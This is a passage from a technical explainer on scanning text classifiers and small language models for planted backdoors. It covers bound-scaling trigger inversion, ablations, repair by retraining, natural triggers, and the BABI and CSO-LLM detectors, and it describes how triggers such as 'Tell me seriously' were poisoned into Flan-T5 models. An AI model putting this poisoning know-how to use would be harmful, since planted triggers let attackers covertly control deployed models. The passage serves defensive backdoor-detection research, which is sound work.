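Changing the scores becomes harder as the weights sharpen, because of the softmax gradient given earlier. Its formula takes two steps to derive. At one position, let $a_k$ be the weight of token $k$ and $w_j$ the score of token $j$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial w_j}=\frac{a_k}{\lambda}\big(\mathbb{1}[k=j]-a_j\big)$$

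where $\mathbb{1}[k=j]$ is 1 if $k$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. The loss depends on the scores only through the blend $\sum_k a_k e_k$. Writing $h_k=e_k\cdot g$ for the slope of the loss in the direction of token $k$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j}=\sum_k h_k\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial w_j}=\frac{a_j}{\lambda}\,\big(h_j-\bar h\big),\qquad \bar h=\sum_k a_k h_k$$

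The factor in front of the bracket, the token's weight divided by the temperature, causes the stall. Suppose that the third token, with score 0, is the right one, so that $h=(0,0,-1)$. Its gradient changes with the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | Weight of the first token | Weight of the third token | Size of the third token's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.082 |
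| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 0.125 | 0.9997 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 |

The gradient shrinks by a factor of almost 60 as the temperature falls from 2 to 0.25. Halving the temperature again, to 0.125, shrinks the gradient by a further factor of about 1,500.

Shen and colleagues run the search with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. A score whose gradient is small but steady therefore still moves at full speed. Adam doesn't compensate well for a sudden drop, because with its usual settings the running average covers about 1,000 steps, and a whole search has only 200. If a score's gradient falls sixtyfold halfway through, the average still reflects the earlier, larger values, and the step falls from 0.5 to about 0.01.

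The same formula appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which action to choose. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives it with action probabilities in place of token weights. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe how escape can be exponentially slow when nearly all the probability is on one wrong action. At first, the best action can even lose probability, because the program is moving away from even worse actions. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this effect a gravity well.

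A small calculation shows how the right token can lose weight. Suppose the present token has a weight of 0.90 and a slope $h$ of 1, a bad token has a weight of 0.09 and a slope of 5, and the right token has a weight of 0.01 and a slope of 0. The average slope is 1.35. The present token and the right token both have slopes below this average, so gradient descent raises both their scores. At temperature 1, however, the present token's score rises at a rate of 0.315 and the right token's at only 0.0135, so the right token's weight falls. In a trigger search the slopes change as the blend moves, so the proofs from reinforcement learning do not carry over in full, but the formula for each step is the same.

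### The algorithm

Bound-scaling needs a way to raise the temperature again when the search has stalled. For one candidate target label, it repeats these steps:

1. Minimise the inversion loss at the present temperature $\lambda$ for a fixed number of epochs.
2. If the loss is now below the bound $\beta'$, divide $\lambda$ by 2.
3. If it is not, multiply $\lambda$ by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to every score.
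4. If every position has a weight of 1 on a single token and the loss is below $\beta'$, save those tokens as the best trigger.

The search inverts ten positions over 200 epochs, using Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.5. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread of 10. The paper does not give the bound, the number of epochs between checks or the starting temperature, though all three affect the search. The method compares the final loss with a separate threshold $\beta$ to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Shen and colleagues set $\beta$ using a quarter of the training models for each task.

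Softmax weights never reach exactly 1, so step 4 must depend on rounding or a tolerance. In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight rounds to 1 when the leading score exceeds all the others by about 27 times the temperature. This takes a lead of 27 points at temperature 1 but only 1.7 at temperature 1/16, so in practice the search can save a trigger only after several successful reductions.

The text differs from the pseudocode in two ways. In the text, the search first adds noise at the current temperature and raises the temperature only if the noise doesn't help, whereas the pseudocode does both at once. The text also describes a return to an earlier temperature, but the pseudocode multiplies the temperature by 5, which does not undo a whole number of halvings. For example, a failure at 0.25 raises the temperature to 1.25, which the search has not used before. Any failure at 0.4 or above raises it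 to the maximum of 2.

With 20 samples, 200 epochs take 4,000 forward and backward passes per label, far less work than testing every token in the vocabulary. *TIJO* (2023) used bound-scaling as a baseline on models that answer questions about images. It reports that bound-scaling converged in 80 to 100 steps but did not detect the backdoors in one of the model architectures.

For sentiment models, Shen and colleagues also use a randomly chosen clean model in the search, as PICCOLO optionally does, to make sure the words it finds are neutral. For named-entity models, which have many pairs of victim and target labels, the scanner searches each pair for 20 epochs and then continues with the two most promising.

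### A run by hand

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show a backtrack. One token is the planted trigger and the other is an ordinary word. Let $p$ be the trigger's weight and $d$ its score minus the other token's score, so that

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\lambda}}$$

The loss follows straight lines between five points:

| Weight of the trigger, $p$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
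| Loss | 1 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

The ordinary word has a loss of 1 and the trigger has a loss of 0.02. A meaningless blend between them has a loss of 0.01, with a ridge on either side. The bound is 0.3 and the starting temperature is 2.

| Check | Temperature | $d$ | $p$ | Loss | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.7 | 0.30 | 0.01 | Halve the temperature |
| 2 | 1 | −5 | 0.007 | 1.01 | Raise the temperature to 2 and add noise |
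| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.18 | Halve the temperature |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 0.999 | 0.02 | Halve the temperature |
| 5 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.999999 | 0.02 | Halve the temperature |
| 6 | 0.25 | 7 | 1 after rounding | 0.02 | Save the trigger |

The search starts with equal scores, where $p$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.94, and descends to the blend. The blend's loss is well below the bound, so the temperature drops to 1. Lowering the temperature moves $p$ from 0.30 to 0.16, past the ridge at 0.2, even though the scores are unchanged. Gradient descent now leads to the ordinary word, and the loss is about 1 at the second check.

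The temperature goes back up to 2. Suppose the noise adds 8 to $d$, less than the noise's standard deviation of 10. Then $d$ is 3 and $p$ is 0.82. This is past the second ridge, so gradient descent leads to the trigger, and the loss stays low each time the temperature drops. If the noise had subtracted 8 instead, the search would have stayed at the ordinary word and needed another backtrack.

Noise has a good chance of moving the search toward the trigger when there are only two tokens, but with 30,522 tokens and ten positions it almost never hits the trigger directly. The search therefore has to follow the smooth surface at high temperature to get there. Shen and colleagues draw a longer path of this kind with two backtracks. The first raises the temperature by one level and ends at another useless token, and the second raises it by two levels and ends at the trigger.

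### Whether the trigger is always the best point

Shen and colleagues justify lowering the temperature on the grounds that the true trigger remains a global optimum at every temperature. If so, lowering the temperature would narrow the search without excluding the trigger.

In the run by hand this is false, because the blend has a loss of 0.01 and the trigger 0.02. The same can happen in a real model, because the relaxed minimum is only a lower bound. The gradient gives a simple test. If the trigger has token $c$ at some position, moving a small amount of weight $\varepsilon$ from $c$ to another token $j$ changes the loss by about

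$$\varepsilon\,(e_j\cdot g-e_c\cdot g)$$

If this is negative for at least one of the other 30,521 tokens at any of the ten positions, then some blend of tokens has a lower loss than the trigger. The trigger's cross-entropy is never exactly zero, so the gradient $g$ will rarely be zero, and it would be surprising if no token met this condition.

However, cross-entropy cannot be negative, so if a trigger has a loss of 0.02, a blend's loss can be at most 0.02 lower. The claim therefore holds to within the trigger's loss, which is close enough for an algorithm that only checks whether the loss is below a bound.

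The more serious difficulty is that many other points may have a loss about as low as the trigger's. A blend with a loss of 0.01 can be far from the trigger, and sharpening it leads to whichever token has the largest weight. The path that Shen and colleagues draw includes such a point.

The trigger's length also complicates the claim. "Immensity" takes up three of the search's ten positions, so other tokens must fill the remaining seven. Some triggers are longer than ten tokens, but Shen and colleagues report that a subset of the trigger's tokens often has a high ASR already. The search therefore needs to find only one of many sequences that work, which is easier than finding one specific sequence. It can also reach a low final loss without recovering the attacker's exact words.

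### What lowering the temperature changes

The softmax can produce the same set of mixtures at every temperature above zero, although the paper describes lower temperatures as focusing the search on a smaller and smaller space. For example, any mixture available at temperature 2 is also available at 0.25, because dividing all the scores by eight gives the same weights at the lower temperature.

This causes a problem for the formal statement of the method, which is

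$$\min\;\lambda\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}<\beta'$$

If a blend satisfies the bound at temperature 1, the same blend satisfies it at any lower positive temperature with proportionally smaller scores. At 0.5, for example, the scores are half as large. Solving the problem exactly would therefore not distinguish a clean model that has a low-loss blend from a backdoored model.

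The temperature changes how the search moves. Adam's steps and the random noise change the scores by fixed amounts, which shift the blend more at a low temperature. Halving the temperature from 1 has the same effect on the blend as leaving it at 1 and doubling all the scores and the step size.

In the earlier clean model with tokens at $-1$ and $1$ (ignoring the third token), the loss is $z^2$, so the blend at $z=0$ has zero loss. At temperature $\lambda$, the loss stays below 0.1 only while the two scores differ by less than about $0.66\lambda$. This allows a difference of 1.3 at temperature 2, but only 0.04 at temperature 1/16. If a step of 0.5 changes the difference to 0.5 at the lower temperature, $z$ becomes 0.999 and the loss is about 1. The search lands on a real token because its steps are now too large to stay at the blend.

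With infinitely small steps, the search would return to the blend after every temperature reduction and never produce a real token. How well bound-scaling works therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the temperature. A defender who reduced the learning rate in proportion to the temperature would lose much of the benefit.

Step 4 of the algorithm protects against blends more directly. It saves a sequence only if every position holds a single token and the loss is low, so a saved trigger's loss is measured on real tokens, whether or not the trigger is a global optimum. If the reasoning about temperatures fails for some model, the search will probably save nothing useful and miss the backdoor.

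### Recognising a dead end by its loss

It is usually impossible to tell whether an optimiser has reached the global minimum or only a local one. Shen and colleagues argue that trigger inversion is an exception, because the attacker trained the model to have a very small loss on the true trigger. If the search settles at a point with a larger loss, that point must be a local minimum, and the search can safely leave it.

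A high loss may show that the search has failed, but the loss can also be low when the search is not near the trigger. In the run by hand, for example, the blend passes the first check and is exposed only at the next temperature. So the search can spend many of its 200 epochs following a blend before the first backtrack.

Even the useful direction depends on how the attacker trained the model. Attackers want a high attack success rate (ASR), and a sample counts as a success as soon as the target label has the highest probability. With two labels, a probability of 60 percent is enough, which corresponds to a loss of 0.51. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* reports a loss of about 0.6 at the true trigger in one moderately trained model and a far higher loss in another.

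If the bound is below the trigger's loss, a search that reaches the exact trigger fails the check, so the scanner raises the temperature, adds noise and moves away from the trigger. A higher bound would avoid this, but it would also let the search settle on weaker tokens and make backdoored models harder to separate from clean ones.

### Loss curves on one question-answering model

Shen and colleagues plotted the loss of three searches on a backdoored question-answering model from TrojAI round 8, the model on which ASCC and UAT had failed. At first, bound-scaling behaves much like ASCC, and its loss falls quickly to a low value at a blend of tokens. The loss later rises as the temperature drops, then falls again and stays low after the search backtracks and adds noise. Shen and colleagues report that the search ends at the planted trigger.

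This matches the intended mechanism well. But this is one model, and because the noise makes the search random, another run on it could take a different path or fail. Repeated runs with different noise would show how often the search recovers within 200 epochs.

### Removing temperature reduction or backtracking

An ablation on 120 models is better evidence. For each of the three tasks, Shen and colleagues took 20 backdoored and 20 clean models and ran the scanner without one of its parts. They report precision (the share of flagged models that really are backdoored) and recall (the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags):

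| Version | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No temperature reduction | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| No backtracking | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Full method | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.98 |

The ranges are across tasks. (The published table labels both its first and third columns as question answering. The first is presumably sentiment, which comes first in the paper's other tables.)

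These figures imply that the full method detected 54 of the 60 backdoored models and flagged one of the 60 clean ones. Without temperature reduction, it detected 55 but also flagged 42 clean models, or 70 percent, which makes it of little use as a scanner. The increase from one flagged clean model to 42 is far too large to be chance.

The version without temperature reduction classifies models by the loss of a blend of tokens. A fairer comparison would convert the blend to real tokens and measure their loss, as a defender with a fixed temperature would probably do. That should remove many of the false alarms, though it would probably miss more backdoors. The ablation is therefore strong evidence against trusting the loss of a blend, but weaker evidence that gradually reducing the temperature is the best way to reach real tokens.

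Backtracking has a smaller effect. Without it, the scanner detected 45 backdoored models instead of 54, with one false alarm in both cases. It detected three fewer models in each task, but a larger test could easily show a benefit half or twice that size.

Backtracking also combines a higher temperature with random noise, and the noise may matter more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the largest of 30,522 draws is typically about 41. If 10 is the variance, the largest is about 13. Adam changes a score by at most about 0.5 per epoch, so it would need at least about 26 epochs to match even the smaller figure. After noise this large, most of the leading tokens are new ones picked at random, so the step is close to a restart, although Shen and colleagues describe their method as more moderate than restarting the whole search. A version that restarted from random scores at temperature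 2 would show whether keeping the old scores helps.

### Using the inverted trigger to remove the backdoor

A defender who has found a trigger may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. Shen and colleagues write the repair as training on a difference of two losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}\Big[\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)-\ell\big(f(x\oplus\hat t;\theta),\hat y\big)\Big]$$

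where $\hat t$ and $\hat y$ are the inverted trigger and target label. The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second pushes triggered texts away from the target label. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the second term could in principle grow for ever and ruin the model. The paper's appendix describes a safer procedure. It inserts the inverted trigger into a fifth of the texts, gives them their correct labels, and trains the model on them together with the unaltered texts.

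The results are averages over 20 backdoored models per task:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.980 | 0.051 |
| Named entities | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.957 | 0.032 |
| Question answering | 0.727 | 0.720 | 0.998 | 0.091 |

The ASR drops from 0.96–1.00 to 0.03–0.09, and accuracy falls by at most two percentage points. Even a clean model would have an ASR above zero, because it makes ordinary mistakes. The repaired sentiment models misclassify about 11 percent of normal reviews, so little of the backdoor seems to remain in them.

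It is less clear how much of this is due to the inverted trigger. The repair uses 10 percent of the training data, far more than the 20 samples per class the search needs, and further training on clean data alone can weaken a backdoor. Shen and colleagues do not report a comparison with the same training without the inverted trigger.

The results on other attacks make the missing comparison more important. Hidden Killer uses a sentence structure as its trigger, so no string of ten tokens can reproduce it, yet the repair still reduced its ASR from 0.978 to 0.095. The inverted string may activate some of the same features inside the model as the sentence structure, or the clean data may have caused most of the reduction. For an attack that replaces words with chosen synonyms, the ASR fell from 0.958 to 0.072. The repair worked less well against SOS, where the ASR fell from 0.922 to 0.256. SOS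 trains the model to respond only when all the trigger words are present.

In *PromptFix*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of repair with much less data. They used 100 backdoored DistilBERT models from TrojAI round 6 and gave the defender only two or four samples. They adjusted the learning rate and number of steps for the smaller dataset and left out the clean reference model. The average ASR fell from 91 percent to 12 percent with two samples and 11 percent with four. But accuracy also fell, from 88 percent to 64 percent with two samples and 71 percent with four, in a task where guessing gives about 50 percent.

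When Zhang and colleagues repaired models with film reviews instead of the product reviews they were trained on, increasing the number of samples from two to eight raised accuracy from 67 to 80 percent and cut the remaining ASR from 19 to 8 percent. On Hidden Killer, their repair left an ASR of 62.5 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for Shen and colleagues. The models and settings differ, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that the larger clean dataset explains much of the original result.

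Zhang and colleagues also print three of the triggers that bound-scaling found. For the planted phrase "intense felt constitutions immensity", it returned ten tokens that include "grandmaster", "ambassador" and "renaissance". None of the three results shares a token with its planted trigger. Zhang and colleagues' changes to the search may have made it less accurate, and three examples are weak evidence of how often it misses every planted token. Still, removing a backdoor evidently does not require recovering the attacker's words, since the average ASR of the planted triggers fell sharply over the 100 models.

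*PromptFix* never converts the trigger to text. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a "fixing prompt", a few extra vectors that the defender puts in front of every input. The training alternates between finding the blend of tokens that best activates the backdoor and adjusting the prompt to cancel its effect. With two samples, accuracy was 76 percent, 12 points higher than with the bound-scaling repair, but the ASR was also slightly higher, at 16 percent. With four samples, accuracy was 75 percent, compared with 71 for bound-scaling, and the ASR was about 11 percent for both.

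## Words that sway a clean classifier

A scanner can flag a clean model even if it measures every candidate trigger on real text. Measuring real tokens removes false alarms caused by blends of tokens that match no text, but not those caused by ordinary words. For example, adding "magnificent" to a negative film review should make a good sentiment model more likely to label the review positive, even if no one has planted a backdoor.

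Even with the relaxation gap closed, such words can make a clean model look backdoored. The search then finds the lowest loss that real text can reach, which may be tiny even in a clean sentiment model. *CSO-LLM* compares a clean and a backdoored copy of Flan-T5-small, a small language model. In the backdoored copy, the planted phrase "Tell me seriously" gives negative reviews an average probability of about 99.4 percent of being positive. In the clean copy, the words "infectious thoroughly incontournable" give them about 99.8 percent. Any loss threshold that catches the planted phrase would therefore flag the clean model too.

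The same paper includes a search that considers only real tokens and ranks them by how far they move the predictions. Across all the published tests, this search flagged 76 of 80 clean models. It has no relaxation gap, so all 76 false alarms came from real text.

### Natural triggers in downloaded models

A natural trigger is real text that, when added to inputs, makes a clean model assign them one label, because of either something the model legitimately learned or a bias in its training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports a search for such triggers in 14 publicly downloadable text classifiers. Five were trained on IMDB film reviews, five on short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and four on AG News, which has four news topics. The search used PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling on 40 or 80 samples, and ASR was then measured on the full test sets.

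Every model had a natural trigger of at most ten words with an attack success rate above 80 percent. One word reached 85 percent on one IMDB model. Four words reached more than 94 percent on three of the Rotten Tomatoes models, and two to six words reached more than 90 percent on the news models.

Some of these triggers are easy to justify. "Compelling refreshing refreshing" turns negative reviews positive, and all three words are praise. Others look like accidents of the data. In one model, the single word "tomatoes" turned about 90 percent of positive reviews negative. Perhaps reviewers mention Rotten Tomatoes, or its "rotten" rating, more often when they dislike a film, though the paper has no test of this. (Its experiments on causes use image classifiers.)

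Under the paper's definition of a backdoor, the trigger must not change a human reader's judgement. "Tomatoes" meets this requirement, but "compelling refreshing refreshing" may not, especially in a short review. For text, the paper approximates the requirement by counting inserted words, so both pass.

The paper also argues that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either. That is a fair point about "tomatoes", and a buyer might want to know about such a word before using the model. But "tomatoes" is still a false alarm if she wants to know whether her supplier tampered with the model.

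Shen, Liu and colleagues found similar triggers in *Hardening Modern Pre-trained NLP Models Against Backdoors*. "Torpedoes cyber filmmaking" made a classifier label positive IMDB reviews as negative, and "giving four because" made one label negative Yelp reviews as positive. The Yelp trigger clearly comes from the dataset's labels, which count reviews with three or four stars as positive.

They then tried to remove the natural triggers. Their procedure works like the repair in the bound-scaling paper, but it repeats the training with different trigger lengths, since training against one length gives little protection against others. The table shows the average ASR of the triggers that bound-scaling found before and after this hardening, and after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data:

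| Dataset | Original models | After fine-tuning | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 72% | 77% | 8% |
| Movie Review (short film reviews) | 93% | 92% | 34% |
| Yelp | 91% | 90% | 34% |

Because the averages cover both directions and all trigger lengths up to 64 tokens (32 for Movie Review), they make natural triggers look stronger than short phrases usually are. A Movie Review text averages 21 words, so a 32-token trigger can outweigh the review, and the classifier is then hardly wrong to change its label.

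Fine-tuning left the natural triggers about as effective as before, but it cut the ASR of three kinds of planted backdoor from above 90 percent to as low as 15 percent. This makes sense because clean reviews continue to train the model to treat "refreshing" as praise but do not reinforce a planted phrase. A trigger that weakens under clean fine-tuning might therefore be more likely to be planted, though Shen and colleagues do not try using this as a test.

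They do show that natural triggers cause false alarms. On 40 sentiment models from TrojAI round 9, PICCOLO flagged four clean models and bound-scaling flagged three. After hardening of the clean models, both scanners flagged none and still caught as many backdoored models as before. (The text describes 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, but the published rates fit 24 and 16.)

A buyer cannot apply this remedy herself, because she does not know which models are clean. If she hardened the suspect model, she would probably weaken any planted backdoor along with the natural triggers. In the hardening study, Shen and colleagues propose that honest developers harden everything they publish. Until they do, a scanner has to distinguish planted words from natural ones in unhardened models.

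### Comparing with a clean model

PICCOLO and bound-scaling can both use a clean reference model to avoid words that sway a clean classifier. Li and colleagues and *CSO-LLM* both object that a defender with a clean model could simply use that model. The reference model is meant to deal with words typical of the target class, so *CSO-LLM* goes too far in claiming that earlier scanners ignore this problem.

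A reference model also has an easier task than the model the buyer wants. It only has to recognise "magnificent" as praise, and a small classifier trained on public reviews could probably do that.

A reference model helps less with biases in the training data. If its developers trained it on other reviews, "tomatoes" may not affect its output, and the word will look like a planted trigger. A reference trained on the same data would share the bias, but the buyer rarely has that data, and the attacker may have poisoned it.

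### Word blacklists

Another remedy is to remove words typical of the target label before the search begins. Most tasks have no complete list of such words, so a scanner has to create one. It can give a language model each token on its own and exclude those for which the model assigns the target label a probability above some cut-off, though the cut-off is difficult to choose.

*CSO-LLM* illustrates this with the backdoored Flan-T5-small model. To make it, the Penn State group behind the paper inserted "Tell me seriously" into 0.5 percent of the negative reviews in an IMDB training set and changed their labels to positive. The phrase then had an ASR of 100 percent. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean reviews was 90.9 percent, compared with 92 percent for the clean copy.

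The backdoored model assigns "positive" a probability of at least 98 percent when given only the word "seriously", so excluding tokens above any lower cut-off would delete the most important word of the trigger. Excluding a fixed number of tokens works no better. "Seriously" ranks 521st by this probability, so excluding the top 521 or more deletes it. Excluding only the top 520 keeps it but leaves too many decoys, meaning natural triggers that rank above the planted one. By its effect on negative reviews, "seriously" ranks 830th among about 30,000 tokens. Even if all 520 excluded tokens ranked ahead of it, removing them would only raise it to 310th, and the search keeps just 20 candidates.

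This dilemma comes partly from using the suspect model to make the list, since the backdoor itself may raise the probability for "seriously". Li and colleagues made their list with Flan-T5 before fine-tuning. They excluded 3,088 tokens with a probability above 80 percent for "positive" and 3,028 with a probability above 65 percent for "negative", and neither group included "seriously".

A base model is often easier to obtain than a clean model for the task, and the objection to reference models applies less strongly to it. However, it has to be clean too, and the cut-off still matters. Lowering the cut-off from 85 to 65 percent for "positive" raises the number of excluded tokens from 1,789 to 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary. Even so, the list that Li and colleagues used missed some decoys, including "sănătos", Romanian for "healthy", and "eficiency", a fragment the tokenizer produces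 from "deficiency" but the model treats as a misspelling of "efficiency".

### BABI: a penalty on resemblance

Li and colleagues' method, BABI, keeps a small blacklist and adds a penalty computed from the model's internal activations. A decoy should produce activations similar to those of target-class texts, whereas an innocuous planted phrase should not. The penalty therefore works like a blacklist without a fixed cut-off.

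Let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be the clean texts with label $t$, and $\mathcal{D}_{-t}$ the clean texts with other labels. For a candidate trigger $z$, the first part of the score is

$$M_t(z)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\sum_{s\neq t}\;\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s}\Big(p(s\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\Big)$$

Here $p(s\mid x,z)$ is the probability of label $s$ when the model receives the text $x$, the candidate and an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?". $M_t$ is 1 if the model gives the true label probability 1 despite the candidate, and $-1$ if it gives the target label probability 1. $-M_t$ is the average margin in favour of the target.

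The second part uses the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector that an inner layer computes for the text $x$, the penalty and the full score are

$$K_t(z)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_t|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_t}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(z)\big),\qquad L_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,K_t(z)$$

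In $\phi(z)$, the candidate replaces the whole review. "Magnificent" by itself should produce a vector similar to a positive review's, which raises its score. In this section, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, not a temperature.

BABI scores each non-blacklisted token individually and keeps the best 20. It then adds every permitted token to each of these, tries all orders, and keeps the best 20 pairs. It extends these pairs to triples in the same way.

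Li and colleagues tested it on ten Flan-T5-small models fine-tuned on the SST-2 film reviews. Five were clean and five had a backdoor triggered by "Tell me seriously". For three of the backdoored models, the poisoned reviews were negative reviews relabeled as positive. For the other two, the trigger appeared only in reviews that were already positive, so every label was correct (clean-label poisoning). The defender had 50 clean reviews per class, $\lambda$ was 40, and $\phi$ came from the third encoder block.

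"Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. The published lists of triples cover two of these models, and the exact phrase ranks second in one list and first in the other. "Sănătos" and "eficiency" ranked high as single tokens but were not among the top pairs. The planted words stayed in the top 20 over a wide range of $\lambda$.

To detect a backdoor, BABI averages the margin and the share of flipped samples over the five best triples, and compares the two labels. A region of the resulting plot contains the five true cases and none of the 15 false ones. This is encouraging, but Li and colleagues drew that region using the same ten models. Those models all had the same architecture and task, and the five backdoored ones had the same trigger.

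### What remains after removing the class's own features

The later penalty in *CSO-LLM* builds on a method for image classifiers. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) observe that a target label can get a high score from both its normal features and the backdoor, while any other label has only its normal features. If a detector suppresses the normal features, only the backdoor should remain.

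They make the argument precise for a linear classifier, where label $k$ gets the score $w_k\cdot v$ for a feature vector $v$. A simple detector finds the highest score that any vector of length 1 can give each label. The modified detector considers only vectors at right angles to all clean examples $v_i^{(k)}$ of that label:

$$l_k=\max_{v}\; w_k\cdot v\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert v\rVert_2=1,\quad v\cdot v_i^{(k)}=0\ \text{ for all } i$$

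If a clean label's weights are a combination of its own examples, every permitted vector is orthogonal to those weights, so the label's highest score is 0. The target label's weights also contain a part $b_\perp$ that comes from the poisoned examples and lies outside the span of the clean ones, so the target label's highest score is $\lVert b_\perp\rVert > 0$.

For example, suppose the clean label has weights $(5,0,0)$ and its examples lie along the first axis. The target label has weights $(0,3,2)$, where the backdoor added the 2, and its examples lie along the second axis. The simple detector gives the clean label a score of 5 and the target label $\sqrt{13}\approx 3.6$, so it flags the wrong label. With the constraint, the clean label scores 0 and the target label scores 2.

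Yang and colleagues say that the assumption about the weights holds for multi-class support vector machines and perceptrons. In the usual forms of these models, though, a label's weights also contain negative multiples of other labels' examples, so a clean label's score would shrink without reaching 0. A strict constraint also fails if the clean examples span the whole space, because no nonzero vector is orthogonal to all of them. For neural networks, Yang and colleagues therefore use a penalty based on cosine similarity, called class subspace orthogonalization (CSO).

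### The penalty in CSO-LLM

A trigger for text is an addition to an existing input, so *CSO-LLM* measures the change that the candidate causes. It compares this change with the direction from a text of another class to a text of the target class:

$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_t|\,|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{-t}}\;\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{D}_t}\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\;\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)$$

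$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,C_t(z)$$

The vector $\phi$ now comes from the last token at the chosen layer, so its size does not depend on the length of the text.

Comparing the change with $\phi(x')$ itself, the vector of a positive review, is not enough, because two reviews have much in common besides their sentiment. Suppose a negative review has the vector $(4,1)$ and a positive one $(4,3)$, where only the second entry represents sentiment. "Magnificent" changes the negative review's vector by $(0,1)$, and the planted trigger changes it by $(1,0)$.

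| Comparison with | "Magnificent" | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The positive review, $(4,3)$ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The difference between the reviews, $(0,2)$ | 1 | 0 |

The simpler comparison penalises the trigger more than the decoy, while the comparison with the difference correctly penalises the decoy more. This is consistent with the experiments on the Flan-T5-small sentiment models, where a search with the simpler penalty detected 34 of 80 backdoored models and the same search with $C_t$ detected 77.

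In the model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the new penalty changes the order of the candidates completely. With $\lambda=50$, the published values for four of them are:

| Token | $M_t$ | $C_t$ | $M_t+50\,C_t$ | Rank by $M_t$ | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 11.1 | 5 | 724 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
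| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

"Seriously" alone has little effect on the label ($M_t$ = 0.798), but it moves the model's activations much less towards positive reviews than the decoys do. Most of the cosine similarities for the full phrase are slightly negative.

The published ranks do not fully match the published values. "Infectious" has a worse total than "MUST" but a better rank. This mismatch probably doesn't affect the main result, because the gap between "seriously" and the decoys is large.

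The penalty largely determines the ranking here. $M_t$ can vary by at most 2, and with $\lambda=50$ a difference of 0.04 in $C_t$ has the same effect on the score. For "seriously" to rank second, nearly all the other tokens, including neutral ones, must have a $C_t$ above about 0.1. This is plausible because both differences in the formula subtract the same vector $\phi(x)$. If $\phi(x)$, $\phi(x')$ and $\phi(x,z)$ were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine would be 0.5, so a value near zero is unusual.

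### Choosing the layer and the weight

The defender must choose the layer and the weight $\lambda$ for each model, and *CSO-LLM* proposes a way to do so without separate clean models. She fine-tunes ten copies of the suspect model on her clean samples and ten more to respond to a trigger of her own, "nb cf". She picks the layer where this trigger has the most negative cosine similarities, then the $\lambda$ that detects the most of her own backdoors while flagging fewer than 10 percent of the copies without one. In the published tests, $\lambda$ was 30 for all models. The layer differed between models. For Flan-T5 it was the fourth decoder block in the small version and the sixth in the large one, and for Qwen3 it was the 18th layer in the 0.6B model and the 22nd in the 4B model.

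If the suspect model is already backdoored, a little fine-tuning on clean samples may leave the backdoor in the supposedly clean copies. When a detector correctly finds it there, the procedure counts a false alarm and may reject that $\lambda$. The defender could then end up with a setting that misses the backdoor. The high detection rates suggest that this did not happen often in the tests, but the paper does not discuss this problem.

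The decision rule also needs a threshold. With fewer than five labels, *CSO-LLM* flags a model if its largest average margin is above 0.9. The appendix supports this choice with a plot of ten clean and ten backdoored Qwen3-0.6B models. An ordinary defender would not have these models, although she might be able to use her own copies instead. With five or more labels, the method tests whether the largest margin is an outlier. For seven labels, the largest margin has to exceed about the 99th percentile of a distribution estimated from the other six. Six margins are too few to estimate a 99th percentile well, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

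### Searching tokens and searching embeddings

*CSO-LLM* minimises the same score $J_t$ in two ways. The discrete search works much like BABI. It keeps the 20 best sequences of real tokens and stops adding tokens when the score improves by less than 5 percent. It then averages the margins of the five best sequences for each label and takes the best sequence as its estimate of the trigger.

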